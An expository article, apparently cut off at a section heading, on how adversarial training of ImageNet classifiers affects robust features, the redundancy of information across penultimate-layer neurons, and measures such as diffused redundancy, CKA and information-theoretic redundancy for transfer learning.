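# How adversarial training changes the spread of information across a network's neurons, and what follows for transfer to new tasks

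## Adversarial training, learned features and transfer

Adversarial training makes a classifier harder to fool. During training, an attack algorithm slightly alters each input to push the network towards a wrong answer, and the network learns from the altered input with its correct label. Researchers developed the method for security, but it also changes how the network represents its inputs. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Do Adversarially Robust ImageNet Models Transfer Better?*, found that image classifiers trained this way are often better starting points for new tasks. Nanda, Speicher and colleagues (2023), in *Diffused Redundancy in Pre-trained Representations*, found that a small random part of a layer can perform nearly as well as the whole layer, and that this holds more strongly after adversarial training than after ordinary training. These findings raise the question of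 whether adversarial training changes where in a layer the useful information sits, and whether that matters when someone reuses the layer for another task.

### Attacks on a classifier

An adversarial example is an input altered, usually too slightly for a person to notice, so that a classifier gets it wrong. Microsoft's *Adversarial robustness as a prior for better transfer learning*, a blog post by the team behind the 2020 transfer study, shows a photograph of a pig that a classifier labels "airliner" with very high confidence after a tiny change to its pixels. The classifier was trained on ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes.

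Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, argued that this fragility needs no exotic explanation, because even a linear classifier has it. A linear classifier multiplies each pixel by a weight, adds up the results and answers according to the sign of the total. For example, an image might have 10,000 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1, and every weight might be either +0.01 or −0.01. The image scores +0.6, and a positive score means "pig". An attacker who may change each pixel by at most 0.01 lowers the brightness wherever the weight is positive and raises it wherever the weight is negative. Each change lowers the score by only 0.0001, but all 10,000 together lower it by 1, to −0.4. (This ignores pixels that are already fully black or white.) Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out, typically moving the score by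 about 0.01.

In general the shift is *εmn*, where *n* is the number of inputs, *m* is the average magnitude of the weights and ε (epsilon) is the largest change the attacker may make to any one input. An attacker can therefore cause a larger shift in a bigger image. Goodfellow and colleagues attacked deep networks as if they were linear, using the gradient of the network's error with respect to the pixels in place of the weights. One such step, with ε = 0.25, made a network for handwritten digits misclassify 89.4% of the altered images. Training on attacks of this kind reduced this to 17.9%.

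### The training objective

Ordinary training looks for weights that make the average error on the training data small. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote adversarial training as the same search with an attack inside it:

$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(x+\delta,\,y;\,\theta)\Big]$$

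Here *x* is an image, *y* is its correct label and *D* is the distribution of such pairs. θ stands for the network's weights. *L* is the loss, a number that grows as the network assigns less probability to the correct label. The alteration δ is a list of changes, one for each value in the image, and ‖δ‖ is its size. The inner maximum is the largest loss that an alteration of size ε or less can cause. The expectation 𝔼 averages this worst-case loss over the data, and the outer minimum means that training seeks weights that keep the average low. The attacker chooses δ after the weights are set, with full knowledge of them. If ε is 0, the image can't be altered, and the formula reduces to ordinary training. A network trained at ε = 0 is called a standard model, and one trained at a larger ε is called a robust model.

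The meaning of a given ε depends on the norm used to measure the change, and two norms are common. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. The attack on the linear classifier above has an ℓ∞ size of 0.01 and an ℓ2 size of 1. ImageNet networks usually take colour images of 224 by 224 pixels, or 150,528 values. On such an image, an ℓ2 limit of 3 allows a change of about 2/255 to every value at once, or a change from black to white in three pixels and none elsewhere. An ℓ∞ limit of 4/255 allows a change twice as large as the first but rules out the second.

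Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network, so training approximates it with projected gradient descent (PGD). PGD repeatedly alters the image by a short step that raises the loss, pulling it back inside the limit if the step went too far. Training then updates the weights as usual, using the altered image. By Danskin's theorem, a result from optimisation theory, the gradient of a maximum is the gradient at the point where the maximum lies. This justifies the method for convex functions, but neural networks aren't convex, so for them the theorem is more of a motivation than a guarantee. Mądry and colleagues tested the approximation by starting PGD from 100,000 random points around the same image, and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. This suggests that much worse alterations, if they exist, are hard for a gradient-based attack to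 find.

### Reusing a layer

ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer image classifier, turns an image into a list of 2,048 numbers and then computes class scores from that list with a single linear layer. The list is the output of the penultimate layer, and each number in it counts as one neuron. Transfer learning means adapting a network trained on one task, such as ImageNet classification, to another.

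There are two usual ways to transfer a trained network to a new task. Fixed-feature transfer replaces the last layer with a new linear classifier, called a linear probe, and freezes all the other weights. The probe learns the new task from the penultimate layer's activations. With a ResNet-50 and a ten-class task, the probe has 20,490 trainable parameters, while the frozen part of the network has more than 20 million. Full-network transfer also replaces the last layer but then retrains every weight, which takes more computation and usually gives higher accuracy.

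How information is spread across neurons matters most directly for fixed-feature transfer. A linear probe can only take weighted sums of the existing neurons' activations, so its accuracy is evidence about the information in the layer that a linear classifier can read. Full-network transfer can change how the layer spreads information during training, so the original arrangement is only a starting point.

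### What robustness costs

Before 2020, a decent rule of thumb was to reuse the network with the highest ImageNet accuracy, because Kornblith, Shlens and Le had found that more accurate networks also transfer better. By that rule, adversarial training should hurt transfer, because it usually lowers clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that a model gets right. It does so while raising robust accuracy, the share the model still gets right under attack. Robust accuracy is measured for a particular norm, ε and attack, and a weak attack makes it look too high, so many comparisons use AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks.

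Salman and colleagues measured the clean ImageNet accuracy of networks they trained at different values of ε in the ℓ2 norm. WRN-50-2 and WRN-50-4 are versions of ResNet-50 that are two and four times as wide.

| Network | ε = 0 | ε = 0.5 | ε = 1 | ε = 3 | ε = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 69.79% | 65.49% | 62.32% | 53.12% | 45.59% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.80% | 73.16% | 70.43% | 62.83% | 56.13% |
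| WRN-50-2 | 76.97% | 75.11% | 73.41% | 66.90% | 60.94% |
| WRN-50-4 | 77.91% | 76.52% | 75.51% | 69.67% | 65.20% |

A very small ε barely lowers accuracy (ResNet-50 scores 75.76% at ε = 0.03). Larger networks also lose less accuracy as ε grows. Between ε = 0 and ε = 5, the small ResNet-18 loses 24 points and the widest network loses 13. *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) compared 30 more recent robust ImageNet models from the public leaderboard RobustBench with standard models of the same architecture. The robust models were still 8.5 points less accurate on average, with individual results ranging from 20.5 points below the standard model to 0.4 above it.

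### Robust and non-robust features

The usual explanation for why adversarial training lowers accuracy on clean images is that it removes clues that help classify them. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) illustrate this with a toy problem in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*. The label is +1 or −1, and one input, also +1 or −1, matches it, say, 95% of the time. Many other inputs each carry only a trace of the label. Suppose there are 10,000 of these, each with an average of 0.03 times the label and a standard deviation of 1. Each is of little use alone, but their mean has a standard deviation of only about 0.01 around ±0.03, so its sign matches the label more than 99% of the time.

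If an attacker moves every input by 0.06, the weak inputs shift from an average of +0.03 to −0.03, and the classifier that was right more than 99% of the time is wrong more than 99% of the time. A change of 0.06 barely affects the strong input, so a robust classifier has to rely on that input, which limits its accuracy to 95%. Tsipras and colleagues proved that any classifier with 99% clean accuracy on their problem has at most 19% robust accuracy.

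In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) turned this into a general account. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image into a number, scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1. With labels of ±1, a feature is useful if 𝔼[*y·f(x)*] is above zero, meaning that it tends to rise and fall with the label. A useful feature is robust if this correlation stays above zero even after an attacker picks the worst allowed δ for each image, and non-robust otherwise. Standard training does not distinguish between the two kinds. Adversarial training penalises the network for using non-robust features, so the network loses whatever accuracy they provided.

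Are non-robust features real signals, or just noise that a network happened to latch onto? Ilyas and colleagues tested this on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. They altered each training image slightly so that a standard network assigned it to a randomly chosen class, and then relabelled the image with that class. To a person the result is a mislabelled dataset, in which a picture of a dog may carry the label "ship". A new network trained on it still got 63.3% of the original, unaltered test images right, against 95.3% after training on the original data and 10% for guessing. Almost the only link between image and label in the new dataset was the alteration itself, so the alterations must contain patterns that also predict the class in ordinary photographs. ("Almost", because Gabriel Goh showed that a small amount of robust signal leaks through as well.)

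This account is now standard, but it has gaps. Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, describe adversarial examples that exploit a weakness specific to one trained network and have little effect on copies trained from a different random start. Adversarial training protects against these too, so it does more than remove non-robust features from a standard model. They also repeated another experiment from the 2019 paper, which trains a standard network on images rebuilt to match a robust network's penultimate activations. This should produce a robust model if choosing the right features is enough. At an ℓ∞ limit of 8/255, the resulting model reached 2.0% robust accuracy, against 61.6% for adversarial training. Crawford and colleagues attribute the shortfall to non-robust features that survived in the rebuilt images.

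*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) argues that non-robust features are useful only under supervised training, the setting in which they were first identified. If so, a network that loses them might become less accurate on ImageNet without its features becoming less useful for other tasks. That inference is loose, though, because a linear probe is itself a supervised classifier.

The theory is about which features a network uses, and mostly not about how they are distributed across its neurons. A feature in this sense can be a single neuron or a weighted sum over hundreds of them. A network can carry one robust signal in any number of its neurons, so although robust training in the toy problem moves the classifier from 10,000 inputs to one, this doesn't show that it concentrates information in fewer neurons.

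### One family of networks

Much of the evidence on robust representations comes from the 67 networks that Salman and colleagues trained for their transfer study and then released. The four architectures in the table above account for 40, each at ε = 0 and at nine ℓ2 values from 0.01 to 5. Another 15 cover three of those architectures at five ℓ∞ values from 0.5/255 to 8/255. The last 12 cover six other architectures, each at ε = 0 and at an ℓ2 ε of 3. All 67 were trained from scratch on ImageNet for 90 passes through the data with the same optimiser settings, and robust training always used a three-step attack. Madry Lab's *robust-imagenet-models* (2023) hosts the weights, with the architecture, norm and ε in each file's name.

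Two ResNet-50s from this family differ in very little besides ε, so a difference between their penultimate layers probably comes from the adversarial training. Few groups have the compute to train such a set themselves, because with three attack steps each weight update takes roughly four forward and backward passes, compared with one in standard training.

But studies that all use the same weights don't fully replicate one another. The family has only one network per setting, so these studies can't estimate how much a measurement would vary if training were repeated from a different random start. A recipe that suits standard training may also leave the robust networks undertrained, in which case an apparent effect of robustness could come from stopping training early. Clean accuracy is also confounded with ε. The ResNet-50 at ε = 3 is more robust than the standard one but 13 points less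 accurate on ImageNet. Comparing WRN-50-4 at ε = 1 (75.51%) with the standard ResNet-50 (75.80%) partially addresses this because their accuracies nearly match, though the two networks differ in width.

All 67 are also convolutional networks, and robust training methods have since changed. The robust models in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (2026) include two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-L, and a modern convolutional network, ConvNeXt-L. All three were trained for 300 passes through the data, with a different optimiser and stronger data augmentation.

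## How the spread of information across neurons is measured

Information can be "distributed" across a layer in several senses, and even in simple cases a layer can meet one of them without meeting another. Suppose a layer of 2,048 neurons encodes which of two equally common classes an image belongs to. In one version, ten neurons each identify the class perfectly and the other 2,038 produce only noise. In another, every neuron is weakly correlated with the class, like the weak inputs in the toy problem of Tsipras and colleagues. Each activation averages +0.07 for one class and −0.07 for the other, with independent noise that has a standard deviation of 1. The sign of a single activation then predicts the class correctly only 53% of the time, but the sign of the sum of all 2,048 does so more than 99.9% of the time.

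Ten neurons carry the information in the ten-copy layer, while all 2,048 carry it in the faint-trace layer. Removing one neuron loses no information from the ten-copy layer and almost none from the faint-trace layer. The two layers behave very differently, however, when a classifier uses only a random subset of neurons. A random 10% of the ten-copy layer has about a 65% chance of including at least one of the ten useful neurons, and without one the classifier can only guess. In the faint-trace layer, every random 10% gives an accuracy of about 84%.

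Nanda and colleagues similarly distinguish redundancy from diffusion. They call a layer redundant if some subset of its neurons performs about as well as the whole layer, and they call the redundancy diffused if many random subsets do. A layer can be redundant without its redundancy being very diffused, for instance if training puts everything important into the first 64 neurons. Neither property indicates how many different features the layer encodes, which researchers estimate by other means, such as sparse autoencoders.

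### Diffused redundancy

Nanda and colleagues pick a random subset of a layer's neurons, train a new linear probe on that subset alone, and compare its test accuracy with that of a probe trained on the full layer. They define diffused redundancy (DR) as

$$\mathrm{DR}(g,T,\delta)=1-\frac{1}{|g|}\,\min\Big\{f:\ \frac{1}{|\mathcal{M}_f|}\sum_{m\in\mathcal{M}_f}\frac{T(m\odot g)}{T(g)}\ \ge\ \delta\Big\}$$

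Here *g* is the layer and |*g*| is its number of neurons. Each *m* is a list of ones and zeros that marks which neurons to keep, and 𝓜<sub>f</sub> is the set of all lists that keep exactly *f* neurons. *T(g)* is the accuracy of the full-layer probe, and *T(m⊙g)* is the accuracy of a probe trained on the kept neurons. The tolerance δ is the share of full-layer accuracy that subsets must retain on average. The formula takes the smallest subset size that meets this standard and gives the fraction of neurons the layer could do without.

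For example, if a layer of 2,048 neurons has a full-layer accuracy of 90% and δ is 0.9, subsets must average 0.9 × 90% = 81%. If random subsets of 205 neurons reach that average and smaller ones don't, DR is 1 − 205/2,048, or about 0.90.

Nobody can compute this exactly, because the number of ways to choose 205 neurons from 2,048 has 288 digits. Nanda and colleagues instead try a few subset sizes and draw five random subsets at each, so their DR values are coarse. If 10% of the neurons pass the test but 5%, the next size down, does not, the true DR could be anywhere between 0.90 and 0.95.

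The average in the formula also hides the difference between redundancy and diffusion. With δ = 0.9, the ten-copy layer needs 304 neurons and the faint-trace layer needs 334, which gives them similar DR values of 0.85 and 0.84. But at 304 neurons, one in five random subsets of the ten-copy layer misses all ten useful neurons and scores 50%, while the others score 100%, giving a standard deviation of 20 points. Subsets of the faint-trace layer all score about 90%.

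This is why Nanda and colleagues also report the standard deviation across their five subsets, and treat a small one as the sign of diffusion. If only certain neurons were useful, some subsets would include them and others would not, so accuracy would vary widely. But with only five subsets, there is about a one-in-three chance for the ten-copy layer at 304 neurons that every subset includes a useful neuron and the measured standard deviation is zero. A small standard deviation at one subset size is therefore weak evidence. The evidence is much stronger if the standard deviation stays small across many sizes and several datasets, especially at small sizes, where a layer with only a few useful neurons would be detected.

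The relative threshold is a bigger problem for comparing models. With δ = 0.9, a model with 90% full-layer accuracy has to reach 81%, but a model with 70% only has to reach 63%. Suppose 205 neurons give 80% in the stronger model and 64% in the weaker one. The weaker model passes at this size and the stronger one fails, so the weaker model gets the higher DR even though its 205 neurons are 16 points less accurate. A probe with 55% full-layer accuracy on a two-class task needs only 49.5%, which it could get by guessing. Standard and robust models often differ in full-layer accuracy on a new task, so a comparison of their DR values should include the accuracy curves, which Nanda and colleagues plot.

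DR is also a fraction of the layer's width, so a network with a higher DR can still need more neurons than one with a narrower layer. A DR of 0.90 in a ResNet-50 means keeping about 205 of the 2,048 neurons in the penultimate layer. A DR of 0.80 in a ResNet-18, whose penultimate layer has 512 neurons, means keeping about 102, or half as many.

How the probes are trained could also affect the result. Nanda and colleagues train every probe for 50 passes through the data with the same learning rate and penalty on large weights, whatever the subset size. A probe on the full layer has far more weights to fit than a probe on a subset, so it may overfit more on a small dataset. That would lower *T(g)*, the denominator in the formula, and raise DR for a reason that has little to do with how the layer stores information.

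### Centered kernel alignment

Nanda and colleagues also compare a subset with the full layer without training a probe, using linear centered kernel alignment (CKA). Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019) introduced it as a way to compare neural networks in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*. It measures how similarly two sets of neurons arrange the same images:

1. Pass *n* images through the network and record the activations as two tables, *X* and *Y*, with a row for each image and a column for each neuron. The two tables can have different numbers of columns.
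2. Subtract each neuron's average from its column.
3. Within each table, take the dot product of every pair of rows. This gives two *n* × *n* tables, *K* = *XX*ᵀ and *L* = *YY*ᵀ, whose entries are large where two images produce similar activations.
4. Multiply each entry of *K* by the matching entry of *L*, add up the products, and divide by the sizes of the two tables:

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}L_{ij}}{\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}K_{ij}^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_{i,j}L_{ij}^2}}$$

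The CKA score is 1 if the two sets of neurons give the same pattern of similarities between images, up to an overall scale, and 0 if their activations are uncorrelated. CKA can replace accuracy in the DR formula, in which case *T(g)* is 1 because a layer's CKA with itself is 1.

A high CKA score doesn't guarantee equal probe accuracy, mainly because CKA gives most weight to the directions in which activations vary most. Kornblith and colleagues show this by rewriting the score as a sum over pairs of directions, each pair weighted by the product of their variances. For example, suppose a layer has ten independent signals, each with a variance of 1. One signal appears in ten neurons, and the other nine appear in one neuron each. The repeated signal then has a total variance of 10. If the other nine neurons are deleted, the CKA between what remains and the full layer is still 10/√(10² + 9 ×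 1²), or 0.96, although a probe for any of the nine lost signals would do no better than chance.

In a study of redundancy, a high CKA score between part of a layer and the whole layer may mean that the layer repeats one strong signal many times, rather than all of its information. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) lists duplicated features and unequal scaling among the things that change a linear CKA score even when two networks compute the same function.

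In *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, Ding, Denain and Steinhardt (2021) measured the problem in BERT, a language model. They deleted the last layer's directions of variation one at a time, starting with the weakest, and computed the CKA between the original layer and the reduced one. It fell below the CKA between two copies of BERT trained from different random starts only after 97% of the directions were gone. By then, the accuracy of a probe that classified sentences as positive or negative had fallen from 80% to 63%, where guessing gives 50%.

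*What Representational Similarity Measures Imply about Decodable Information* (Harvey, Lipshutz and Williams, 2024) proves that linear CKA is an average over prediction tasks. In each task, every image has a random target value, and a linear readout with a penalty on large weights is fitted to each set of neurons to predict those values. The CKA score is the agreement between the two readouts, averaged over many random targets and normalised. A transfer dataset is only one task, so two representations can agree well on average but disagree on that task.

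CKA can be low while accuracy stays the same, so Nanda and colleagues go too far when they call high similarity a necessary, though not sufficient, condition for similar accuracy. *Reliability of CKA as a Similarity Measure in Deep Learning* (Davari, Horoi and colleagues, 2022) gives a counterexample. It starts with two classes of images that a linear classifier separates, then moves one class far away from the other in a direction that leaves the boundary and the margins unchanged. The same classifier still works on both versions, but the CKA between them can fall sharply. Moving a single image far enough can have a similar effect. In practice, CKA seems to track a network's behaviour only loosely. *Similarity of Neural Network Models* (2023), a survey of such measures, describes tests in which researchers deleted neurons from ImageNet networks or changed networks in other ways, and no measure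 was consistently best at tracking the change in behaviour.

Two further properties limit what CKA can show about spread. First, rotating the activations, which means replacing the neurons with perpendicular combinations of them, doesn't change CKA. A rotation can spread one neuron's signal over all 2,048, and the CKA between the original layer and the rotated one is still exactly 1. So CKA between two whole layers contains no information about how either spreads its signals across neurons. Only comparing part of a layer with the whole provides that information. *Decoding Alignment without Encoding Alignment* (2026) makes the broader point that measures of this family compare what a linear readout could extract, and can miss differences in how a population of neurons is organised. Second, the usual estimate of CKA is too high when there are few images. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation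 Hypothesis* (2026) describes a corrected version that is close to 0 when two representations agree no more than expected by chance.

Probe accuracy is the better test for questions about transfer. CKA is a useful second check that needs no labels, but it can't replace the probe. Nanda and colleagues also favor accuracy, and use it for most of their comparisons, because it depends strongly on the downstream dataset while CKA barely does.

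### Degrees of redundancy and vulnerability

Information theory offers more direct answers to how many neurons carry a piece of information and how much goes missing with one of them. The mutual information *I(X;Y)* between a set of neurons *X* and a label *Y* is the number of bits by which knowing the activations reduces uncertainty about the label. In principle one could split this quantity into every possible kind of shared and separate contribution, but the number of kinds grows so fast that the split becomes impractical beyond a handful of neurons. Gutknecht, Rosas and colleagues (2025) propose two averages in *Shannon observables* that avoid the full split:

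$$\bar r=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i;Y)}{I(X;Y)}\qquad\qquad \bar v=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{n} I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i})}{I(X;Y)}$$

The average degree of redundancy, *r̄*, is the sum of the information each neuron carries about the label on its own, divided by the information all the neurons carry together. If several neurons carry the same information, the sum counts it several times and *r̄* exceeds 1. The average degree of vulnerability, *v̄*, is the sum of the information that would be lost by removing each neuron *i* while keeping all the others, *X*₋ᵢ, divided by the same total. Both averages range from 0 to *n*, the number of neurons.

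Gutknecht and colleagues illustrate them with three neurons that are each either 0 or 1:

| System | How the label relates to the neurons | *r̄* | *v̄* |
|---|---|---|---|
| COPY | All three neurons equal the label | 3 | 0 |
| XOR | The label is 1 if an odd number of neurons are 1 | 0 | 3 |
| UNIQUE | One neuron equals the label and the other two are unrelated to it | 1 | 1 |

In COPY, any one neuron is enough to determine the answer, so losing another removes no information. In XOR, one or even two neurons provide no information about the answer, because the third can still flip it, so all three are needed. In UNIQUE, the answer depends on only one neuron.

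*r̄* and *v̄* can both be 0, so they are not opposites, though these examples make them look that way. Both are 0 when any two of three neurons together reveal the information but none reveals it alone. For example, the three neurons could store the remainders of *a*, *a* + *Y* and *a* + 2*Y* after division by 3, where *a* is chosen at random from 0, 1 and 2. Each neuron alone reveals nothing about *Y*, but any two determine it, so losing one does no harm.

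Averages can also hide a mixture. Gutknecht and colleagues describe a system of four neurons and a two-bit label, in which one bit is the XOR of two neurons and the other bit is copied in the remaining two. The system has *r̄* = 1 and *v̄* = 1, the same as UNIQUE, although no part of it works like UNIQUE. A high *r̄* also doesn't mean that any single neuron is enough. The ten-copy layer has an *r̄* of 10, and the faint-trace layer has an *r̄* of about 7 because its 2,048 tiny contributions add up to about seven times the total. Both layers have a *v̄* close to 0. Random subsets of the two layers behave very differently, but neither average shows this, so the averages complement DR and its standard deviation but can't replace them.

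Gutknecht and colleagues applied both averages to ten small networks trained from different random starts to classify handwritten digits. Three of the hidden layers in each network had five neurons each, so those layers could be compared fairly. Activations could take only eight values because, with continuous activations, almost every image gives a neuron a different value and mutual information stops being meaningful.

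Redundancy rose sharply in all three layers during the first pass through the data. It then levelled off in the earliest layer, but dipped and rose again in the two deeper layers. By the end of training, the earliest layer was less redundant than either deeper layer in every run. Vulnerability fell over training in every layer and every run. In these networks, ordinary training without adversarial examples made information about the digit available from more neurons and less dependent on any one of them. Any effect of adversarial training on spread has to be measured against this baseline.

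Training with dropout on one layer, which switched off one randomly chosen neuron in that layer for each training image, lowered the layer's vulnerability by roughly a factor of 100 and left accuracy almost unchanged. Redundancy rose only moderately, and only in the earliest of the three layers. So a training method can make a layer much less dependent on single neurons without making each neuron carry much more information on its own.

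It isn't clear how well this approach would work on a layer like ResNet-50's. The averages take little compute, and Gutknecht and colleagues calculated them for an image-compressing network with up to 2,048 neurons in a layer. They found zero vulnerability in those wide layers, up to numerical error. But with 2,048 neurons at eight levels each, nearly every training image probably produces a unique pattern, even with one neuron missing. Vulnerability would then be zero whatever the network had learned. Mutual information also includes everything that any decoder could extract, however complicated, while fixed-feature transfer can use only what a linear probe can extract.

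### Retrained and frozen readouts

Some studies remove neurons and then train a new probe on those that remain, as Nanda and colleagues do, to test whether the information is still present. Others set the removed neurons to zero and leave the rest of the network unchanged, including its original output layer, which tests whether the network relied on the removed neurons.

The two tests can give opposite results. Suppose two neurons both output 1 for a pig and 0 for anything else, and the network outputs "pig" if their sum exceeds 1.5. If one neuron is set to zero, the sum never exceeds 1, so the network never outputs "pig". But no information is lost, because a new probe with a threshold of 0.5 would be right every time. Conversely, a neuron may carry plenty of information about a class, but removing it won't change the network's output if the output layer gives it a weight of zero.

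Gutknecht and colleagues write this distinction as an equation. When someone removes neuron *i* and keeps the old readout, the average loss, measured in bits, rises by

$$\Delta_i = I(X_i;Y\mid X_{-i})+\text{(change in decoder mismatch)}$$

The conditional information is what no readout could recover. Decoder mismatch is the extra loss that a readout incurs because it isn't the best possible one for the activations it receives, and it usually grows when the activations change and the readout doesn't. An ideal retrained readout has no mismatch, which leaves only the information that is really lost. (A linear probe isn't ideal in this sense, so even a retrained probe can miss information that is present in a nonlinear form.)

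In their digit networks, they silenced one neuron at a time with the readout frozen and compared the drop in accuracy with that neuron's share of *v̄*. The rank correlation was 0.72 over all three layers, though it ranged from 0.47 in the earliest to 0.83 in the deepest. Silencing a neuron cut accuracy by 2.8% to 16.9% on average, depending on the layer, but by less than 0.3% in layers trained with dropout.

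The match was much weaker in larger networks. In *Much Easier Said Than Done*, Hayne, Suresh and colleagues (2022) studied four convolutional networks trained on ImageNet (AlexNet, VGG16, MobileNetV2 and ResNet101). For each class and layer, they sorted the neurons into 16 equal groups by how strongly each neuron preferred the class and how active it was overall. They trained a probe on each group, then silenced the group in the otherwise intact network and recorded how far the correct class fell in the network's ranking.

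Probes did well on neurons that strongly preferred the class and on neurons that strongly preferred other classes, since low activity in those neurons is also informative. Silencing a group of neurons did the most damage when the group preferred the class and was highly active. Many groups that supported an accurate probe therefore had little effect on the network's answer. The damage also depended heavily on the class. Silencing the most damaging group in one AlexNet layer lowered the rank of "bookcase" by nearly 300 places, while "junco", a small bird, never fell by more than 60 in any layer.

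A high DR doesn't by itself show that a network would keep working if most of its neurons failed, because measuring DR involves training a new probe on each subset of neurons. DR is the right test for fixed-feature transfer, since anyone reusing the layer trains a new probe anyway.

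## What happens when neurons are removed from standard and adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers

Nanda and colleagues removed random neurons from the penultimate layers of two ResNet-50s trained on ImageNet, one standard and one robust. The robust model was one of those released by Salman and colleagues, trained at an ℓ2 ε of 3. Nanda's group trained new linear probes on random subsets of the 2,048 neurons for four target datasets: CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes), Oxford-IIIT Pets (37 breeds of cat and dog) and Flowers (102 kinds of flower).

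### Random removal with a retrained probe

In the standard model, a random 20% of the neurons came within 5% of the full layer's CIFAR-10 accuracy. The robust model had a higher DR on all four datasets, meaning that it needed a smaller random share of its neurons to come close to its own full-layer accuracy. Accuracy varied little between random subsets in either network, which suggests that the useful neurons aren't confined to one part of the layer.

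Nanda and colleagues show most of this gap as curves, but they give some figures for CKA. In the robust model, a random 10% of the neurons had a CKA above 0.9 with the whole layer, while the standard model needed a much larger share to score as high. Two random subsets of the robust model, each with 10% of the neurons, had a CKA of about 0.8 with each other, while subsets of the standard model needed 20% to reach a similar score.

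For comparison, if all 2,048 neurons were independent and equally variable, a random 10% of them would have a CKA of √0.1, or about 0.32, with the whole layer. Two random 10% subsets would have a CKA of about 0.1 with each other, and only because they share a few neurons. Both real networks are far from this independent case, and the robust one is further from it than the standard one.

These CKA scores don't use the relative threshold that favours less accurate models in comparisons of DR. But the robust model could get these scores because a few strong signals are repeated across its layer, even if only a few neurons carry the weaker signals that a probe might need.

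Nanda and colleagues report DR values for standard models at δ = 0.9, which means a subset of neurons must keep 90% of the full layer's accuracy. ViT-S/16 and ViT-S/32 are small vision transformers, which process an image as a grid of patches.

| Standard model | DR on Pets | DR on CIFAR-10 | DR on Flowers | DR on CIFAR-100 | Neurons | ImageNet accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG16 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 4,096 | 73.36% |
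| WRN-50-2 | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 2,048 | 77.00% |
| ResNet-50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 2,048 | 80.07% |
| ResNet-18 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 512 | 69.23% |
| ViT-S/16 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 384 | 64.82% |
| ViT-S/32 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 384 | 55.73% |

The target dataset matters as much as the network. The standard ResNet-50 needs about 205 neurons for Pets but about 1,638 for Flowers. Nanda and colleagues suggest that CIFAR-100 and Flowers need more neurons because they have more classes. That is plausible, but ImageNet's contents may also contribute, since it includes over a hundred dog breeds and very few flowers. The table contains only six distinct values, so the gap between 0.20 and 0.50 may be a single step between the subset sizes they tried.

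They also report the same trend for ResNet-18, WRN-50-2 and VGG16, with the standard versions losing accuracy sooner than the robust ones as neurons are removed. Random subsets of neurons also worked on harder tasks, including ImageNet itself and Places365, a large collection of scenes in 365 categories. Classifiers usually do worse on ImageNetV2, a newer test set for the ImageNet classes, than on the original test set, and this gap stayed about the same as neurons were removed.

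DR also differed with the kind of adversarial training. A ResNet-50 trained at an ℓ∞ ε of 4/255 generally had less DR than one trained at an ℓ2 ε of 3. The ℓ∞ limit allows alterations up to twice as large in ℓ2 norm as the ℓ2 limit does, so the lower DR isn't explained by training against smaller alterations. DR may therefore depend on which alterations a network learns to resist as well as their size. With only one network of each kind, though, some of the difference could be chance.

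### Differences in the training recipe

The two ResNet-50s differ in more than adversarial training. Nanda and colleagues took the standard one from timm, a public library of image models, and it scores 80.07% on ImageNet. The standard ResNet-50 in Salman and colleagues' family of models scores 75.80%. Recipes that get a ResNet-50 to 80% usually involve longer training and heavier data augmentation, and either could change how the penultimate layer spreads information. The comparison therefore doesn't separate the effect of adversarial training from that of the recipe.

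The table gives some reason to worry about this. The standard ResNet-50 and the standard WRN-50-2 have equally wide penultimate layers, and neither was adversarially trained. Yet the WRN-50-2 has the higher DR on every dataset, by 0.30 on both CIFAR-100 and Flowers. The cause could be the plainer recipe used by Salman and colleagues, the source of the WRN-50-2, or the network's wider inner layers. If the recipe is responsible, the ResNet-50 comparison exaggerates the effect of adversarial training.

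The WRN-50-2 pair is a fairer test because Salman and colleagues trained both networks with the same recipe, so the main difference is ε. Nanda and colleagues report the usual trend for this pair too, so differences in recipe probably can't explain all of the trend. But the standard WRN-50-2 already has a DR of 0.95 on CIFAR-10 and Pets at δ = 0.9, so adversarial training can't raise it much there. Most of any improvement has to come on CIFAR-100 and Flowers.

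Differences in training recipe seem to matter much less for ResNet-18 than for ResNet-50. The standard ResNet-18 comes from timm and the robust one from Salman and colleagues, so their recipes may still differ. But timm's model scores 69.23% on ImageNet, close to the 69.79% of the standard ResNet-18 that Salman and colleagues trained.

Even in the WRN-50-2 pair, the robust network is 10 points less accurate on ImageNet. A poorer fit to ImageNet, whatever its cause, might change how a network uses its last layer. A useful control would be a standard WRN-50-2 stopped early in training, when its accuracy matched the robust network's, but Nanda and colleagues didn't include one.

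They also didn't measure DR across the nine ℓ2 values of ε for which Salman and colleagues provide models of this architecture. If adversarial training raises DR, then DR should rise as ε goes from 0.01 to 5. Clean accuracy hardly changes at the smallest values, so a poorer fit would be an unlikely explanation for a rise there. The experiment would be easy to run because all the weights are public and linear probes take little compute.

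### Which classes lose accuracy

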